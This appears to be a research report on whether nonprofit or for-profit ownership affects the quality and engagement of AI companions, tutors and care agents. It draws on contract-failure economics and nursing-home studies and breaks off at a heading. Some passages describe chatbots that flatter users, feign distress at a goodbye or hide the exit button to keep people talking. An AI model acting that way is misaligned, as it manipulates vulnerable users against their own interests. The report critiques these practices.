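# Nonprofit and for-profit ownership of AI companions, tutors and care agents: effects on quality and engagement

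## Ownership forms, AI services, and what quality and engagement mean

An AI companion is a chatbot built for a continuing personal relationship with its user. When someone is still talking to it at one in the morning, the app can let the conversation end or prolong it by asking another question. The user has no good way to tell which choice is better for them, because an extra hour that a lonely person needs can feel much the same at the time as one that deprives them of sleep and makes them slightly more likely to stay up talking the next night.

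Families who pay for nursing homes, childcare or hospital care can hardly judge its quality, a problem economists call contract failure. For decades, researchers have compared nonprofit and for-profit providers of these services to see whether ownership makes a difference. The same question applies to AI companions, AI tutors and AI systems that help look after people who are old or ill. A provider that earns more when users stay longer may gain by flattering them or making it hard to leave. Whether a different kind of owner would act differently depends first on what the law allows each kind to do.

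### Who controls a provider and who may take the surplus

An organisation's ownership form determines who legally controls it and who may receive its surplus, the money left after it pays its costs. The form also affects who can sue over managers' duties to the organisation and its purpose, though a customer injured by a private provider can usually sue for damages whatever the provider's form. The rules described here are American.

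In an investor-owned company, shareholders elect the directors and may take the surplus as dividends or through a higher share price. They can also sue directors and officers on the company's behalf. Hwang and Lund (2025) point out in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that shareholders have a motive to use these rights, since overpaying an executive leaves less money for them.

Private equity is a form of investor ownership with a time limit. A private equity firm raises a fund, buys companies, often with borrowed money, and aims to sell them at a profit within some years. Howell (2021) described the roles in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. The firm's professionals, called general partners, pick the companies, change their management and prepare them for sale. Limited partners, typically pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and university endowments, supply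 the capital and share in the proceeds. They do not run the companies, and their rights against the firm come mostly from the partnership agreement. The fund typically lasts ten years, with a possible extension of one or two, according to Tuck School of Business' *Note on Limited Partnership Agreements* (2003). MedPAC (2021), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, notes that the term "private equity" can also include venture capital, which buys stakes in young companies and has paid for much of the AI industry. In health care, the term mostly refers to buyout funds.

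A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to those who control it, a rule lawyers call the nondistribution constraint. Carlson and Calder (2018) explain in *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* that this rules out stock and dividends. The rule permits reasonable pay for directors and staff, but the law does not clearly separate a generous salary from a disguised payout. With no shareholders to elect it, the board often chooses its own successors. In most states, only the attorney general can step in if directors misuse the money, and Hwang and Lund observe that attorneys general generally lack the resources and the incentive to watch closely. However, a court opinion published by the California Courts mentions a state law that lets a nonprofit's members sue on its behalf under certain conditions. That may not help much in practice, since the only members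 of the foundation in that case were its directors.

Elected officials or their appointees control a government-owned service, such as a county nursing home or a state school, and any surplus stays in public hands. Voters can replace the officials, but people harmed by the service may find it hard to sue, because American governments are immune from many suits unless they consent. A state agency that buys an AI product from a company has the powers of a customer rather than an owner, and the company keeps any profit from the contract.

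A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Shareholders still elect the board and may take the surplus, but Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named public benefit. A chatbot's users would surely count among the people affected, but they cannot enforce this duty. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $50 billion, 2% is $1 billion of stock. Directors must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but they need not publish the report unless the company's own rules require it.

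Some companies combine these forms. Hwang and Lund give the examples of Carlsberg, a for-profit brewer controlled by a nonprofit foundation, and Anthropic, a public benefit corporation that makes the chatbot Claude and whose founders gave a charitable trust power over the company. Such companies are mission-bound, meaning they have investors, but a nonprofit, a trust or a legal purpose limits what the investors can demand.

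### Companions, tutors and care agents

Character.AI is one of the best-known companion products. Users talk or role-play with characters that they or other people have made. Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*, reports that the company holds account data for about 21 million users, at least 2.1 million of them minors. Fewer people will be active in any one month. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. On 2 December Character.AI (2026), in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, named a buyer for the platform and said that it would keep operating.

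Most people who turn to AI for company do not use a specialised companion app. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, cites British research on people who use AI for emotional support, of whom only 5% used chatbots marketed for companionship. Linthicum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions*, a report from a workshop Stanford organised with Anthropic, describe companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category". Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, go further and apply the word "companion" to any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. General assistants also have far more users. In June 2026, TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that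 ChatGPT's app had passed a billion users a month. If one in forty of them used it for company, they would outnumber everyone with a Character.AI account. The ownership of general assistants therefore matters here at least as much as that of specialised companion apps.

The best US figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that about half of adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. A chart in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) shows that 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. These percentages represent very roughly 27 million and 11 million people, and the two groups probably overlap. Younger adults are more likely to use chatbots in these ways, and Pew Research Center's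 *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) gives the breakdown by age.

An AI tutor teaches a learner or practises with them, and adapts to their mistakes. One example is Khanmigo, which the nonprofit Khan Academy launched in 2023 and designed to lead students towards an answer with questions and hints. Counting the users of tutors is harder, because students also get help from ordinary chatbots. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) summarises another Pew survey, in which 54% of American teenagers said they get help with schoolwork from AI. That figure includes both students who work through a proof with a chatbot and those who copy out a finished essay.

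A care agent is an AI system that supports a person's health, safety or daily living. ElliQ, a talking tabletop device from the company Intuition Robotics, reminds older people to take their medicines, suggests activities and chats with them. New York State's Office for the Aging began giving the devices to older residents in 2022, which makes it a third-party payer, meaning that it pays for a service someone else uses. Third-party payers are common for care agents, and also for tutors, where a school or a parent pays. Pew's list of chatbot uses does not include care agents. The closest use listed is medical advice, which 20% of adults seek from chatbots, but asking a medical question is very different from depending on a device every day.

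### Enjoyment, engagement and lasting benefit

When people argue about whether AI companions, tutors and care agents are good, they often conflate what users enjoy, what providers measure and what leaves users better off months later.

Users can report enjoyment immediately. JCOTS cites a 2025 study in which people overwhelmingly preferred AI-written responses to those of human experts, finding them more compassionate and validating. This finding shows how the replies come across, but not what happens to someone who receives them every day for a year. Knox and colleagues explain the gap with the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to stop smoking. Giving the smoker a cigarette satisfies the immediate want but defeats the wish not to want it. A companion that is always available for one more message may do the same to someone who intends to sleep more or see more of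 their friends.

Engagement is how often, how long and for how many months people use a product, as its provider measures it. The usual measures are session length and return visits. Software logs these automatically, so a provider can see the effect of a change within days. Providers also collect ratings, such as a thumbs-up on a reply. A rating records a user's enjoyment at one moment, but it can affect the product long afterwards if the developer uses it in preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate more highly.

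Lasting benefit is much harder to observe. For a tutor, it might be what a student can do in an exam without the tutor. For a care agent, it might be fewer missed doses or falls, and for a companion, better mood, sleep and friendships some months later. Each measurement also needs a comparison. Knox and colleagues use two: a world in which the user has no AI companion, and a world in which the companion is more responsibly designed. A companion can leave a lonely person better off than they would be without one, but worse off than they would be with a version that encouraged them to ring their sister. The second comparison is the relevant one for ownership, since a different owner would presumably offer a different version of the product.

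The result of an evaluation can also depend on when it ends. JCOTS describes a study of chatbots trained specifically to treat mental health conditions, in which symptoms of depression and anxiety had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible by three months.

The same person can be satisfied with a chatbot, keep using it and have serious doubts about it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who already used general chatbots for emotional support, through interviews and, for eight of them, a four-week diary. Participants valued having something to talk to at any hour, cheaply and without feeling judged. They also described becoming dependent and having only their own side of a quarrel confirmed, and some kept using the chatbots despite knowing these risks. The study can't show how common these experiences are, because it recruited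 only 18 people, all of them already regular users. It also can't show whether they would have been worse off without the chatbots.

### When engagement is a sign of quality

An outsider can infer something about quality from engagement when users can tell whether they are benefiting and can easily leave if they are not. If a student returns to a tutor every week because her marks are going up, that is good evidence in the tutor's favour. Even follow-up questions that prolong a conversation can be useful. JCOTS notes that they may help people learn how to use a chatbot and look for information they would otherwise have missed, but can also draw people into the very long conversations associated with dependency and delusional thinking.

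Time spent is weaker evidence of quality when people stay because they have no alternative. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't." Her usage log would look the same as that of someone who preferred the chatbot to all their friends. The evidence is weaker still when the provider makes it harder to leave. JCOTS describes chatbots that respond to a goodbye with simulated distress, and screens that make the button to continue prominent and the way to leave hard to find. Time spent then rises without any benefit to the user. JCOTS adds that there is little evidence so far that such features cause harm across the population, and most of it is correlational.

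In some services, success should reduce engagement. A good tutor may make itself unnecessary for a given topic, and a care agent that sorts out a prescription in two minutes has done better than one that takes twenty. But short sessions alone do not prove quality, because people also give up quickly on a bad product. To interpret a change in engagement, a provider has to know its cause, which the figure alone does not show.

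### The question in testable form

Suppose two services sell the same kind of product to the same kind of customer under the same regulation. Would a different owner produce less sycophancy and less pressure on users to stay? Sycophancy here means an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users when the facts or their interests do not warrant it.

Differences between nonprofit and for-profit AI services may have causes other than ownership. Khanmigo is a tutor run by a nonprofit, while Character.AI is a companion run by an investor-owned company, and their customers want different things. Any of these differences could explain a gap in how the two treat their users. Regulation also varies. JCOTS counts 16 American states that had passed chatbot laws in 2026 by the end of July, so an app may have duties in one state that it does not have in another.

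Researchers can measure both outcomes without the provider's help. They can present two products with the same mistaken belief or reckless plan and count how often each endorses it. They can also say goodbye to each product and record its reply. Finding out whether users are better off takes longer because researchers must follow people for months alongside a comparison group. Without that evidence, the results could mislead, because an app that never flatters users and lets them leave immediately might still not help them.

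Another problem is that ownership forms are not assigned at random. Founders who already care about their users may be more likely to set up a nonprofit, in which case its good conduct comes from the founders and might have been the same under another form. A conversion, in which an existing organisation changes from one ownership form to another, is a fairer test because the product and its users start out the same. But a new owner may also change the prices and the staff in the same year, which makes it hard to tell which change had the effect.

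## Why a ban on paying out profits could protect quality

The best-known reason to expect ownership to affect quality comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's 1980 article, *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. Other scholars have since expressed his argument mathematically, narrowed it and, in 2026, tried to refute it.

### Hansmann's argument

Hansmann starts with buyers who are "incapable of accurately evaluating the goods promised or delivered" (quoted in Ellman, 1982, *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*). Usually this is because the service is hard to observe rather than because the buyer lacks judgment. A daughter who visits her father's nursing home every Sunday does not see how long he waits for help on a Tuesday night.

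Once a family has paid a for-profit nursing home, any money the home saves on care belongs to its owners, and the family may never learn where the saving came from. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) cites the economist Burton Weisbrod, who reported that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives than nonprofit ones. Sedatives are a cheap way to keep patients calm, and a visiting family can mistake a sedated patient for a contented one.

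The managers of a nonprofit home could make the same cuts, but they are not allowed to pay themselves the surplus. They have less to gain from cheating, so Hansmann expects them to cheat less. Buyers who reason the same way will trust nonprofits more and tend to choose them for services they cannot judge. Competition protects buyers reasonably well when they can judge what they are buying, and Hansmann observes in *Consumer Perceptions of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1981) that nonprofits almost never produce goods such as cucumbers or machine screws.

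All of this requires the ban to hold in practice, because a nonprofit's customers are not much safer than a company's if its director can triple their own salary. Ellman notes that the people who control a nonprofit can get round the ban by overpaying themselves, doing business with it on terms that favour them or sharing out its assets when it closes. Hansmann wanted the law to prohibit all of these practices. American charities already had to follow most of the rules he proposed, but the rules would have been a major change for other nonprofits, such as trade associations.

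### Donors, customers and people who pay for someone else

Hansmann (1980) used the term "patrons" for everyone who gives a nonprofit money, whether as a donor or a customer. Ellman objects that donors and customers have different problems. Someone who pays a charity to feed strangers abroad never sees the food, so they can't check it as they could a dinner they bought for themselves. Ellman would therefore use contract failure to explain only the nonprofits that serve donors.

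Hansmann's 1980 article, however, distinguished donative nonprofits, which get much of their income from grants and donations, from commercial nonprofits, which live mostly or entirely on sales. He stressed the difference again in a 1981 reply to a critic, Professor Permut. Hansmann writes that contract failure is much weaker in the services that commercial nonprofits typically sell, because people buying for themselves have more control over what they get. The market at the time fits this view. About five in six private American nursing homes were for-profit, as were 57% of day-care centres in 1977, so most families evidently did not insist on a nonprofit. Hansmann thinks the legal form matters mainly when competing homes look much alike, or when the customer is too old, ill, inexperienced or insecure to trust their own judgement.

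Those exceptions would cover many users of care agents and most children with an AI tutor. A customer who pays for someone else's use can also be in much the same position as a donor. A son who buys a talking device for his mother, for example, may know as little about what it tells her as a donor knows about a distant feeding station. An adult who subscribes to an AI companion is harder to classify, because they see every reply but may be a poor judge of how a year of such replies affects them.

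The surveys Hansmann discusses on whether buyers trust nonprofits more are small and old. In Permut's telephone poll, 42% of respondents said a nonprofit would treat them more fairly and honestly than a for-profit, 12% said it would not, and 44% did not know or said "not necessarily". Only 28% said they would care whether a nursing home was nonprofit when choosing one. Many people were also wrong about which local organisations were nonprofits, and a clear majority thought Yale University was run for profit. Hansmann replies that few of them had ever had to choose between the organisations they were asked about. He prefers James Newton's survey of 119 people who used child care. Only 8% of them said they did not know their provider's legal form, though some of the rest may have been mistaken. In the same survey, 55% of those with an opinion said parents find it difficult to judge the quality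 of care. The two surveys suggest that people lean towards trusting nonprofits, but they provide no evidence that nonprofits deserve that trust.

### The temptation in numbers

Hansmann's argument leaves open why a founder who wants to be rich would give up the right to the profits. The economists Glaeser and Shleifer offer an answer in a model simple enough to work through by hand.

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a founder first chooses whether the organisation will be for-profit or nonprofit. The founder then sells one unit of the service at a price P and chooses its quality, q, only after being paid. Providing that quality costs c(q), and each further improvement costs more than the last. The buyer cannot prove in court that the quality is poor. In Hansmann's slightly different version, the buyer does not know that it is poor. Glaeser and Shleifer think parents may well notice that a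 school has hired worse teachers, but no contract could have ruled it out.

The surplus is P − c(q). A for-profit founder takes it as income and values it in full. A nonprofit founder can enjoy it only through perks such as a nicer office, longer holidays or an easier day, and so values each dollar at a fraction d, which is less than 1. Both founders also dislike short-changing customers, and they lose b for each unit by which quality falls below the proper standard. This loss may represent a damaged reputation or a bad conscience.

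Let c'(q) be the cost, per unit of quality, of one more small improvement. The for-profit founder improves the service until that cost equals the discomfort the improvement avoids, so c'(q) = b. The nonprofit founder feels only a fraction d of the cost, and so stops when d × c'(q) = b, or c'(q) = b/d. Since d is below 1, b/d is larger than b, and the nonprofit founder stops at a higher quality.

Suppose that c(q) = q²/2, so c'(q) = q, and that b = 2 and d = 0.5. The for-profit founder chooses a quality of 2 and the nonprofit founder a quality of 2/0.5 = 4. Cutting quality from 4 to 2 saves 6 in costs, because c(4) is 8 and c(2) is 2, but causes the founder 4 worth of discomfort. The for-profit founder makes the cut because the saving exceeds the discomfort, while the nonprofit founder does not because the saving is worth only 3 to them.

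The gap in quality shrinks if the nonprofit founder can get around the ban. If loose rules on pay let the founder enjoy 80% of the surplus instead of half, quality drops to 2.5. Glaeser and Shleifer note that nonprofit status reassures buyers only if the founder cannot collect their money, convert the organisation to a for-profit and keep the surplus. A founder who sees an even chance of doing this expects to enjoy 75% of the surplus on average, and chooses a quality of about 2.7. The ban only strengthens a founder's existing reasons for treating people well, so if b is zero, because the founder has no scruples and no reputation to lose, both forms deliver the lowest quality possible.

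Buyers in the model know each provider's legal form and correctly foresee the quality it will deliver. They will pay z for a service that meets the standard, and m less for each unit of quality by which they expect it to fall short. If z is 12 and the standard is a quality of 4, the nonprofit meets the standard and charges 12, while the for-profit falls 2 short and can charge only 12 − 2m.

| Buyers' deduction per unit of shortfall (m) | Form | Price | Cost | Surplus | Founder's net benefit |
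|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For-profit | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| 1 | Nonprofit | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| 3 | For-profit | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| 3 | Nonprofit | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |

The founder does better with a for-profit when buyers care little about the hidden part of quality. If buyers care a lot, even a founder with no interest in their welfare may prefer a nonprofit, because buyers will pay so much less to a for-profit. The founder's choice switches at a deduction of 2. (Glaeser and Shleifer's main text states the rule for this cutoff backwards, but the proof in their appendix is correct.) The choice also depends on buyers knowing which form they are dealing with. If they didn't know, both forms would sell at the same price, and the founder would be better off running a for-profit at any price high enough to cover the nonprofit's costs.

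Glaeser and Shleifer expect nonprofits in markets where quality can fall after the sale, profits are modest, founders care about the cause and customers would find it hard to switch. In markets with both nonprofits and for-profits, they expect the nonprofits to deliver higher quality, though the difference may lie in things that researchers struggle to measure. The same reasoning applies to any mistreatment that hurts the buyer, makes money for the provider and harms the provider in some non-financial way. Flattery fits this reasoning less clearly because buyers may enjoy it.

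Other safeguards can also protect quality. Patients can get a second opinion from another doctor, which may be why nonprofit hospitals are common but nonprofit doctors' practices are not. Diamond buyers rely on certificates from a gemological institute, which is itself a nonprofit. Ghatak and Mueller (2010) cite work by Vlassopoulos in which founders may do better with a for-profit than with a nonprofit once the model includes a way to build a reputation.

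Donations strengthen the case for nonprofits. In a second version of the model, managers value each additional perquisite less than the one before. A donation to a nonprofit therefore makes the next dollar saved on quality less tempting, and quality rises. A for-profit founder who receives the same gift still follows the rule c'(q) = b and keeps the money. This gives a formal reason for Hansmann's view that the argument is stronger for nonprofits that depend on donations. But Glaeser and Shleifer are more confident than Hansmann about nonprofits that depend on sales. Their basic model contains no donations, and the nonprofit in it still delivers twice the quality with the numbers above.

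### Other accounts of what nonprofits do

The model assumes that managers would spend a surplus on their own comfort, but they may want other things. *Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector* (Malani, Philipson and David, 2003) surveys the competing theories, which differ mainly in the goals they attribute to managers.

The economist Joseph Newhouse proposed in 1970 that a nonprofit hospital pursues size and prestige while having to break even. Such a hospital would treat many patients and buy impressive equipment, possibly better than its patients would choose to pay for, but neglect inexpensive, basic care that brings no prestige. Newhouse's theory thus implies high quality where other professionals can see it, but gives less reason to expect it in less visible work, such as how patiently the night staff treat patients. The pursuit of size could be a particular problem for AI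 services, because a nonprofit that judges its success by its number of users may try as hard to keep them as a company that sells subscriptions does.

A nonprofit hospital may also be run for the benefit of its doctors. Glaeser and Shleifer cite a 1973 paper in which Pauly and Redisch treat the nonprofit hospital as a cooperative of physicians, who receive the surplus as pay, facilities and research time. Patients benefit when their interests match the doctors'. A study that looked only at patients might find no advantage in nonprofit ownership, even if the doctors had a strong reason to prefer it.

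Other scholars doubt that nonprofits behave very differently from firms. *Agents Without Principals* points out that managers make the decisions in both, whatever the law says about shareholders. Without shareholders demanding profits, a nonprofit may waste money or spend a customer's fees on activities she would not support if she could see them. The waste could cost customers more than an owner's profit would have. Some founders may also choose the nonprofit form for its tax advantages, which give them no new reason to provide good care. Glaeser and Shleifer do not think tax is the main motive, and note that the Sierra Club, an environmental group founded in 1892, predates the American income tax. If nonprofits behave like firms, researchers should find little difference in quality between similar providers, and perhaps higher costs in the nonprofits.

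Nonprofits could also differ in quality because of the people they attract. A nurse who cares about her patients may stay late without pay, but she may be less willing to do so if an owner can respond by hiring fewer nurses and keeping the savings. Nonprofits could therefore be better at getting extra work from committed staff. In Ghatak and Mueller's model, however, the most dedicated people need not end up in nonprofits. Managers choose the nonprofit form only if their workers' motivation passes a certain threshold, and managers who are themselves motivated enough, by money or by the work, switch to for-profits.

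In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, it is hard to separate the founder's effect on quality from that of the legal form. A nonprofit founder with b = 2, where b measures how much the founder dislikes short-changing customers, delivers a quality of 4. So does a for-profit founder with b = 4. Both deliver 2 more than an ordinary for-profit, so an outsider would see the same gap in either case. Glaeser and Shleifer remark that Mother Teresa could presumably have reassured everyone about her care for the poor even if she had run a for-profit firm.

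Hwang and Lund argue that an organisation's stated purpose, if its members share it, can replace some of the control that shareholders exercise, because it restrains managers and gives staff a common aim. Their theory also helps with cases that contract failure explains badly. For example, a summary by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists Carlsberg among the enterprises the theory covers, even though customers can judge beer by tasting it. If purpose is what matters, a mission-bound company with investors might treat its customers as well as a nonprofit does, and a nonprofit whose managers and staff don't believe in its purpose might do no better than an ordinary firm.

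A purpose may also matter to governments, which often buy services for other people. No contract for an AI care agent could list everything a confused 85-year-old might say to it. In the model in *Nonprofits and the Scope of Government*, a government may do best to hire a nonprofit if the nonprofit's mission is a credible sign that it will keep to the spirit of the contract when something unforeseen happens. For-profit founders may be able to make credible commitments too. *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (Eldar 2026) models founders who receive donations and can either help people directly, for instance by training them, or do business with them, for instance by employing them. Employing people reveals what they can do, so the founder can fit the help to each person. When people's abilities vary enough, both nonprofit and for-profit founders choose to do business with them, and the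 quality of the help is the same.

Studying nonprofits that become for-profits could help to separate these theories. If the ban itself restrains managers, quality should fall after the conversion, even if the same people stay in charge. If the people make the difference, quality should not fall until they leave. If nonprofits already behave like firms, not much should change. If Newhouse is right, the new owners would probably start by cutting the impressive equipment that never paid for itself, and patients might not miss it.

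### Are nonprofits really more trustworthy?

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, rejects almost every step of Hansmann's theory and argues that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits. Enjolras, in *Associative Governance Structure*, had already cited three works from 2003 and 2006 for the narrower point that the nondistribution constraint does not guarantee trustworthiness.

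Hansmann finds that nonprofit managers gain less from cheating than for-profit managers do. The article's first argument is that this comparison is a mistake, because each manager does what is best for themselves, and managers want leisure as well as income. It concludes that both kinds of manager will provide poor service, since it is cheaper and takes less work.

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, each founder already does what is best for themselves, and the nonprofit founder still chooses higher quality. The model leaves out the effort that good quality takes, but this is easy to add. Suppose each unit of quality requires an amount e of personal effort from the founder. The for-profit condition becomes c'(q) = b − e, and the nonprofit condition becomes c'(q) = (b − e)/d. With e = 1 and the earlier values of b and d, quality falls to 1 in the for-profit and 2 in the nonprofit, so the nonprofit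 is still better. Both forms choose the lowest quality only when e reaches 2, where the founder's dislike of effort fully offsets conscience and reputation. The article's conclusion therefore holds for managers who care more about an easy life than about their customers and their good name. Some managers are surely like that, but it would take evidence to show that most are.

The second argument is that buyers can see prices but not quality, so no provider can overcharge them. The article predicts that the price will fall until both nonprofit and for-profit providers can afford only the lowest quality. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, nonprofits avoid this because buyers recognise their status, expect better service and pay more for it. The two accounts therefore differ on whether buyers can infer anything about quality from nonprofit status.

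The article argues more convincingly that dishonest providers can adopt the label too, and that inefficient ones give up little by doing so because they had little profit to lose. In Glaeser and Shleifer's own model, the producers with higher costs are the ones who choose nonprofit status. The label can also attract cheats. Suppose, in the earlier example, that buyers deduct 4 for each unit of shortfall, so they pay 12 to a nonprofit and only 4 to a for-profit. An unscrupulous founder who spends nothing on hidden quality would make 4 by openly running a for-profit, but could instead set up a nonprofit, collect 12 and enjoy perquisites worth 6. The more buyers care about hidden quality, the more a cheat gains from the label, until buyers notice and stop paying extra for it.

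The article accepts that nonprofits are honest in some of their dealings, because a nonprofit has to give away some of its resources to pursue its purpose and has no reason to cheat the recipients. A nursing home might look after its subsidised residents well while skimping on care for those who pay in full. The article objects that customers usually cannot tell which kind of transaction theirs is. This fits Hansmann's view that the theory is weaker for nonprofits that depend on sales for their income, and it gives a user who pays a nonprofit for an AI companion some reason for caution.

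The article's last claim is that contract failure could not explain why nonprofits exist, even if they were more trustworthy, because their existence depends more on people willing to found and fund them than on customers' demand. That may well be right, but it would not show whether nonprofits treat their users better. People might found a nonprofit AI tutor because they want to give something away, and the ban on paying out profits could still restrain whoever runs it twenty years later.

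## Nursing homes: ownership, staffing and deaths

If a ban on paying out profits protects quality anywhere, it should do so in nursing homes. These homes look after people who can no longer live on their own, and many also take patients for a few weeks of rehabilitation after a hospital stay. For-profit owners run more than two-thirds of American nursing-home beds (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016, *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*). Nonprofits and governments run the rest, so researchers have had plenty of homes to compare.

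### Why families can't judge the care

People often enter a nursing home straight from hospital, after a medical crisis. Ben-Ner, Karaca-Mandic and Ren (2012) point out in *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information* that many residents are too impaired to judge their care or describe it to their families. Relatives mostly see things like room size and whether the building looks clean. Most people also have only one experience of a nursing home, and residents' health tends to decline whatever the home does, so it is hard to distinguish the effects of bad care from those of illness.

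Inspectors catch some of the problems that families miss. But Ben-Ner and colleagues cite a federal report on five large states, in which federal inspectors concluded that state inspectors had missed serious problems in 8% to 33% of the surveys compared.

Ronald and colleagues think that complaining or going elsewhere, as unhappy customers normally can, does not work well for people this frail. Competition may not help much either. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?*, a study of Swedish homes, notes that companies compete to win a public contract but face hardly any competition after signing it. They can then cut whatever the contract does not specify.

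The average American nursing home gets 75% of its revenue from governments, according to Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*. Medicare covers short stays for older people, and Medicaid covers people with little money. Both pay a set daily rate that does not depend on quality, so a home that spends less on a resident keeps the difference. Gupta and colleagues also cite research in which published quality scores had little or no effect on demand, so families may do little to punish bad homes by avoiding them.

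### Comparing nonprofit and for-profit homes

Comondore and colleagues published the best-known summary of the evidence, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), in the *BMJ* in 2009. They reviewed 82 studies. Ronald and colleagues report that every statistically significant difference favoured nonprofits in 40 of those studies and for-profits in three. The other 39 had mixed results or no significant differences.

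Comondore and colleagues pooled the figures and found that nonprofit homes scored about 11% higher than for-profit homes on the amount or quality of staffing. Nonprofits also had about 9% fewer pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by lying or sitting too long in one position. They seemed to use physical restraints less and break fewer regulations, but these differences could have been due to chance. The researchers estimated that the United States would have about 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits provided all nursing home care.

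Conversions should offer a fairer test. According to Ronald and colleagues, homes in the United States and Sweden that became for-profit later got worse on some measures. Homes that became nonprofit generally improved, but they had begun to improve before the conversion, so the new legal form can't have caused all of the improvement. Ronald and colleagues also describe a study of 952 for-profit homes in California, in which the most profitable quarter or so had more serious violations than the rest, as one would expect if some of the profit came from skimping on care.

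Ronald and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports a causal link between for-profit ownership and worse care, and that governments should be cautious about funding for-profit homes. They note that an editorial published alongside the meta-analysis implied that observational evidence was too weak to base policy on. One reason for doubt is that different homes attract different patients. Nonprofits will look worse than they are if sicker people seek them out, and better than they are if richer, healthier people do. Researchers can adjust for the illnesses in a patient's records, but not for everything that affects how well someone recovers.

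### How the distance method works

Randomly assigning patients to nonprofit and for-profit homes would solve this problem, because the two groups would be alike on average, but nobody is likely to run such a trial. *Effect of Nursing Home Ownership on the Quality of Post-Acute Care* (Grabowski, Feng and colleagues, 2013) instead compares how far each patient lived from the nearest nonprofit home and from the nearest for-profit one. People tend to pick a home nearby, and few decide where to live with a nursing home in mind.

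To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 patients live nearer to a nonprofit nursing home, and 600 of them choose a nonprofit. Another 1,000 live nearer to a for-profit, and 400 of them choose a nonprofit. If the two groups are otherwise alike, distance changed the choices of about 200 people. Suppose also that 180 patients in the first group are back in hospital within a month, compared with 200 in the second. The difference of 20 must come from the 200 people whose choice depended on distance, so nonprofit care kept one in ten of them from returning to hospital that month.

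This reasoning fails if people who live near nonprofits are healthier for some other reason. They may be, because nonprofits are more common in better-off areas, as Cho and Zhu (2025) show in *Limiting For-Profit Provision in Nursing Home Markets*. Researchers can check whether patients who live near each type of home have similar ages and diagnoses, but not whether they differ in ways nobody recorded. The result also applies only to people whose choice of home depended on distance. Patients whose families would travel farther for a better home might fare differently.

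Grabowski and colleagues studied patients across the United States who entered nursing homes for post-hospital care between January 2004 and June 2005. Using the distance method, they found that patients in nonprofits had fewer hospital stays within 30 days and improved more in mobility, pain and everyday functioning. Simpler comparisons gave inconsistent results across these measures, and the researchers warn that relying on them would have led to the wrong conclusion that ownership had no systematic link with quality (quoted in Healthcare Economist, *Effect of nursing home ownership on quality*, 2013).

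Hirth, Grabowski and colleagues (2014) used the same method for long-stay residents and again found fewer hospital stays among those in nonprofits. But they found evidence that nonprofits had a different threshold for sending someone to hospital. A nonprofit might treat a resident's pneumonia in the home when a for-profit would call an ambulance, so the lower rate of hospital stays doesn't prove that residents of nonprofits were ill less often. Ronald and colleagues still regard the extra transfers from for-profits as worse care, because hospitals expose frail people to infections, falls and delirium, and because a for-profit home may be avoiding the cost of nursing an acutely ill resident.

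### Care that families can and cannot see

The theory of contract failure predicts that for-profit homes will match nonprofits on the aspects of quality that families can see but do worse on those they can't. Ben-Ner and colleagues tested this with 2006 data on 367 homes in Minnesota, of which 99 were for-profit, 219 were nonprofit and 49 belonged to local governments. Minnesota law requires all homes to charge the same price to residents with the same medical condition, so a gap in quality can't be explained by for-profit homes charging less.

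The researchers judged how easily residents and their families could observe each outcome. Nonprofit and for-profit homes did about equally well on the more visible outcomes, but nonprofits did better on the less visible ones. The researchers adjusted for nursing hours, so the gap can't simply be due to nonprofits having more nurses.

This is close to what Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts, but Ben-Ner and colleagues did not use the distance method, so unrecorded differences between residents could explain some of the gap. They also list the ratio of nursing staff to residents as something a weekend visitor can see, but Comondore and colleagues found a clear difference in staffing. Perhaps families can see how many nurses are on duty on a Sunday afternoon but don't know how many a good home needs.

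*Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* covers 10,168 homes and six categories of quality. Among homes with similar prices, for-profits scored lower than nonprofits in 23 of 30 comparisons. All the differences were small, and those among the most expensive homes were not statistically significant.

### What happened when private equity bought nursing homes

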